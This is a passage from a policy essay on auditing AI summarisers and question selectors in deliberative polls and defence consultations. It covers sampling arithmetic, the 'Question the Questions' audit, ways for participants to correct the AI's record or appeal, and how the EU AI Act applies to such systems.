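Both official summaries did worse than the random ones, but the comparison may be unfair. Participants wrote in everyday language and officials in policy prose, so a random participant's text may score higher partly because of its style.

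The share of excluded people means much less than it appears to. Mahajan counted anyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the average as excluded. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 per cent of people fall below that line, so even an excellent summary would seem to exclude that many.

The views of those people are more revealing. On trust, the method classed as excluded 88 per cent of the 193 people who distrusted technology companies and their oversight, but none of the 503 who wrote about how to build public trust in AI. Sceptics weren't always classed as excluded, though. Fewer than 1 per cent of a group labelled as sceptical of AI in education were. The summary on trust also mentioned strong scepticism, so it may have left out the 193 people's particular reasons more than their distrust itself. An auditor should use such scores to decide which answers to read first,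 then read them to judge the omission.

Tracing the summaries back to the answers also revealed a distortion. The education summary reported that people had emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the participants whose answers most closely matched that sentence wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace AI-focused training. A summary of a defence consultation could similarly turn "negotiate instead of rearming" into "diplomacy should accompany rearmament".

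### What a random check of 300 answers can miss

Mahajan had the raw answers, which Britain's defence ministry has not published for its 2024 review. Suppose an auditor did get access to 8,000 answers of that kind and read a random 300 to look for points missing from the summary. If 1 per cent of the answers (80 of them) make a particular point, the chance that none of those is in the sample is roughly

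0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the point at least once. By the same calculation, if all 300 answers are in the right category, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the software misfiled no more than about 80 of the 8,000.

This check works less well for rarer points. If only eight people made a point, there is about a 74 per cent chance that the sample will miss it, and lowering that to 5 per cent would mean reading about 2,500 answers. A point that rare can still be important, because those eight people might be the only engineers who know that a port can't handle the ships in the plan.

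The sample can also easily miss points raised under only one question. With 23 questions, as in Britain's review, each would have about 350 answers, and the sample would include only 13 of them. If a tenth of the people who answered the question on conscription wanted a voluntary scheme, the sample would have about a one in four chance of missing them all. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent for every question, the auditor would need to read about 29 answers to each, or 667 in total.

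If a point appears only once in a sample of 300 answers, an auditor might also dismiss it as an oddity. An auditor who acted only on points that appeared at least three times would miss a point made in 1 per cent of all answers about 42 per cent of the time. When an unfamiliar point appears even once, auditors should search all 8,000 answers for others like it. They could also combine the random sample with the answers that software rates as furthest from the summary.

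A sample of the answers can't show what people never wrote, such as a condition that a writing assistant persuaded them to drop. It also can't show whether 80 similar answers came from 80 people or from one campaign.

### Whether the experts heard the participants' questions

In a deliberative poll, an AI can also influence the outcome by choosing which questions the experts answer. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit for this choice. If n people each propose a question and the panel has time for k, any group of n/k people with a shared concern should get at least one question. With 100 people and five questions, such a group would have 20 people.

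The audit estimates how much each person cares about a question by how similar its text is to the one they proposed. It then looks for a group S and a proposed question q that the panel never heard, such that

smallest u(i, q) in S > largest v(i) in S

Here u(i, q) is the similarity between person i's question and q, and v(i) is the similarity between person i's question and the closest one the panel heard. When this holds, every group member's question is closer to the missing question than any member's question is to any question on the list. The list's score is the size of the largest such group multiplied by k/n, and the list fails if its score is above 1.

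Suppose 24 of the 100 people ask, in different words, whether a strike could lead to nuclear war, but the moderator picks five questions, about cost, troop numbers, allies, legality and timing. The score is 24 × 5/100 = 1.2, so the list fails. If only 15 people had asked, the score would be 0.75 and the list would pass, even though the experts would not have to discuss nuclear war.

De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 expert sessions from three online polls, on American political reform, AI chatbots and AI agents.

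| How the list was made | Range of scores | Sessions scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions (average) | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 |
| The human moderator's choice | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 |
| Questions written by GPT-4o (average) | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 |
| Best selection of participants' own questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 |

The moderators did badly in some sessions. In the worst, a group of about 60 people had no question close to its concern, although 27 would have been enough to qualify for one. The best selection always passes because a program chose it to minimise this score. GPT-4o's average list did worse than the moderator's in two sessions, so an organiser should score the list they intend to use. The audit is now part of Stanford's platform, so they can run it in the break before the panel and replace a question if the list fails.

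The researchers measured how similar the questions' wording was and did not ask participants whether the chosen questions satisfied them. In a deliberation about war, this measure could hide a real disagreement. "Would air strikes deter the enemy?" and "Would air strikes provoke the enemy?" differ by one word, but the people asking them probably want different evidence. The calculation also counts each proposed question as one participant, so someone who proposed nothing has no weight. Stanford and Meta researchers wrote the paper, and Meta's forums supplied four of the 12 sessions, so others should repeat the work.

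The same idea can help choose which comments people see. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) reports an experiment with comments about campus protests on Remesh, the platform the UN used in Yemen and Libya. Adding a requirement to represent groups fairly significantly improved representation without reducing other measures of the conversation's quality.

### How participants could challenge the AI

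Audits rely on someone outside the discussion to notice a fault. Participants know best what they meant, so they should be able to challenge the AI themselves. Six safeguards would let them do so, and some already exist.

| Safeguard | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | EU law requires it for people who interact with an AI. Britain's defence ministry disclosed its tool two weeks after submissions closed. |
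| Correcting a summary of one's own view | Partly. Habermas Machine users could criticise the group's statement, but not a record of their individual opinion. |
| A group vote to reject a summary | Assemblies vote on their final text. Habermas Machine users could only choose between two versions. |
| A minority report | Common in citizens' assemblies. |
| Human override | Stanford's administrators can overrule the software. |
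| An independent appeal body | Absent from the published accounts of Stanford's polls, the UN's dialogues and Britain's defence review. |

Participants need a way to correct the AI's record of their views that goes beyond a feedback button. For example, a participant might say, "I'd support sending troops if parliament votes for it," and the software might file this under "supports sending troops". The organiser should show the participant that category and the summary sentence that relies on it, and allow a few days for objections. Someone other than the sponsor would check any objection against the transcript. If there were more than, say, one valid objection for every 20 participants, the organiser would have to redo the summary. Participants who have since changed their minds could add a note, but the record of what they said at the time should stay unchanged.

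Weinberg also wants participants to be able to see how an AI categorised their words and flag mistakes, and judges that publicly sponsored consultations still largely fall short of this. *DELIBERATION.IO*, by Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, describes an open-source platform that partly meets this standard. According to its developers, participants can change their answers throughout, and outsiders can inspect the code. But changing an answer doesn't correct a misleading summary of it.

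The group can catch other mistakes, such as a claim of agreement that nobody remembers reaching. Chwalisz and colleagues object to feeding transcripts to a model and handing the result back to the group as "what you said". They prefer a rough summary that a facilitator has checked and the group then rewrites. A vote at the end would let the group reject the summary. If most members do, the organiser should publish the individual answers or a human-written version instead of sending the AI's text to the minister.

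A majority may be happy with a summary that leaves out its opponents' views, so any tenth of the group should be able to attach a minority report on the same page as the summary, in its own words and without an AI editing it.

Human override is useful when the software does something cruel, such as cutting off a widow mid-sentence. But people can also use it to cheat, so an independent facilitator should hold the controls and log a reason for each override.

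An appeal body would handle complaints about the organiser, which the organiser can't settle fairly. A parliamentary ombudsman or national audit office could take this role if it could read the log, order a correction and attach a warning to the published result. It would also have to act quickly, because a ruling made after troops are deployed would be of little use to someone who opposed sending them.

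### When some of the record is secret

All these safeguards are harder to apply in defence, where the sponsor may have good reasons to withhold part of the record. The log might identify a soldier who criticised their commander, reveal a weakness in the software or contain classified information about a weapon.

Full publication is the best protection against a dishonest sponsor, because it lets anyone repeat the audit. But removing names may not be enough to protect participants. In the Yemeni consultation, for example, many combinations of party, region and gender applied to only a few people. Publishing the exact instructions would also make the software easier to manipulate next time.

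Delayed publication avoids some of this harm. The organiser could release the log a year after the decision, or when a deployment ends. Until then, they could publish the log's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would later prove that nobody had rewritten the log, but not that it was complete. The main weakness of delay is that the public learns of a distorted summary only after the government has acted on it.

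Security-cleared auditors can read everything before the decision. The public then has to trust people whose evidence it can't see, and the government usually decides who gets clearance and what they may publish. For example, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, sent its report on Russia to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019. Johnson didn't clear it for publication until after that December's election, and it came out in July 2020.

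Auditors with security clearance may also have spent their careers in defence and share the ministry's assumptions. It would help to let the government and the opposition each nominate one auditor, and to bar anyone from blocking or delaying the auditors' "pass" or "fail" verdict, even if their reasons remain secret.

For a decision about war, cleared auditors are the most useful of the three because only they could stop a bad summary in time. Their work should still become public later, and the sponsor should have to justify each item it withholds. Few of the matched prompts would need to be secret, since an auditor can write them about invented incidents. The number of times the assistant refused to answer wouldn't need to be secret either.

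### What EU law says

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but several conditions must all be met. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, someone must sell or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour, and that distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

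A slanted assistant in a deliberation could easily escape this ban. If it left out casualty figures because of a badly written instruction, its maker could deny that the technique was purposeful. A changed answer on a questionnaire may not count as significant harm. War does, but a lawyer would have to show that the assistant made that harm reasonably likely, even though ministers and parliament took the decision to go to war. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also place lawful persuasion outside the ban, along with manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

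The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the prohibitions.

The Act's disclosure rules are more useful to participants. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), since 2 August 2026 people have had a right to know when they are interacting with an AI, and the EU did not postpone this duty when it delayed others. The duty covers an AI moderator or assistant, but may not cover software that reads submissions in the background, because the people who wrote them never interact with it. A separate rule requires publishers to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial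 responsibility for.

Stricter duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. In June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted to postpone these duties, and the change took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply were still unfinished in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The list of high-risk uses includes AI meant to influence an election or referendum. A deliberative poll is neither, so many systems used in public deliberation may never face the stricter duties.

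The Act might not apply to a defence ministry at all. It excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the exclusion also covers practices the Act bans.

It is unclear whether the Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for defence would cover a public deliberation. A ministry could argue that asking citizens about conscription helps it plan the country's defence. Critics could reply that consulting citizens is a democratic purpose even when the subject is military, so the use is not exclusively for defence. The critics seem to have the better argument, particularly if a parliament or university runs the event. The Act's preamble supports them, because it applies the law to military systems that are used for civilian purposes, even temporarily. The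 ministry would have a stronger case for a tool that sorts secret submissions from serving officers.

Courts may eventually narrow the exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Until a court rules, an organiser who wants participants' trust could promise in writing to follow the disclosure rules and the ban, whether or not they apply. In a British or American consultation, where the Act would give participants little help, such a promise might be their only protection of this kind.

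### Audits that change nothing, and audits that cost too much

An audit can become a formality. Weinberg describes public bodies that lack technical staff, write accountability clauses they can't enforce, and routinely waive or poorly exercise their right to inspect a supplier's software. A ministry could then get a certificate from a friendly consultant and be more persuasive than if nobody had checked. Self-assessment has a similar weakness. The organiser questionnaire in the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* asks whether, "in your view", members understood the question. This is useful for learning but unlikely to expose an organiser who slanted the question.

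The best way to keep audits from becoming a formality is to attach consequences to failure. Weinberg proposes that an AI summariser should have to show, in independent tests, that it preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as people do, and that failing should disqualify it from public deliberations. Parliament could also hire the auditors, so that they don't lose future work by writing a critical report. A simple check is to count how many systems fail. If none has failed after 50 audits, either the systems are excellent or the threshold is too low. Planting a few deliberate errors in a summary would show whether auditors can find them.

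A more practical objection is that auditing and appeals cost money, and organisers often turn to AI to save it. Some checks take little time. At 240 words a minute, an auditor could read 300 answers of the length that Britain's review received in about six hours. Asking 100 matched pairs of questions five times each would produce 1,000 answers, which would take about three and a half hours to read at 50 words each. Two reviewers could do both jobs in less than a week, with time to discuss disagreements. Individual corrections and appeals would take longer, because someone has to consider each complaint.

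The objection is often right for a small event. If 40 people produce 300 short answers, a facilitator can read them all in a day, and producing and properly auditing an AI summary would take longer. Organisers can also match the checks to the tool. Speech captioning software needs a few spot checks, while a model that writes the summary a cabinet will read before voting on a war needs every available check. If a sponsor says it has no time to audit such a model, people should read the answers instead, even if only a random sample.
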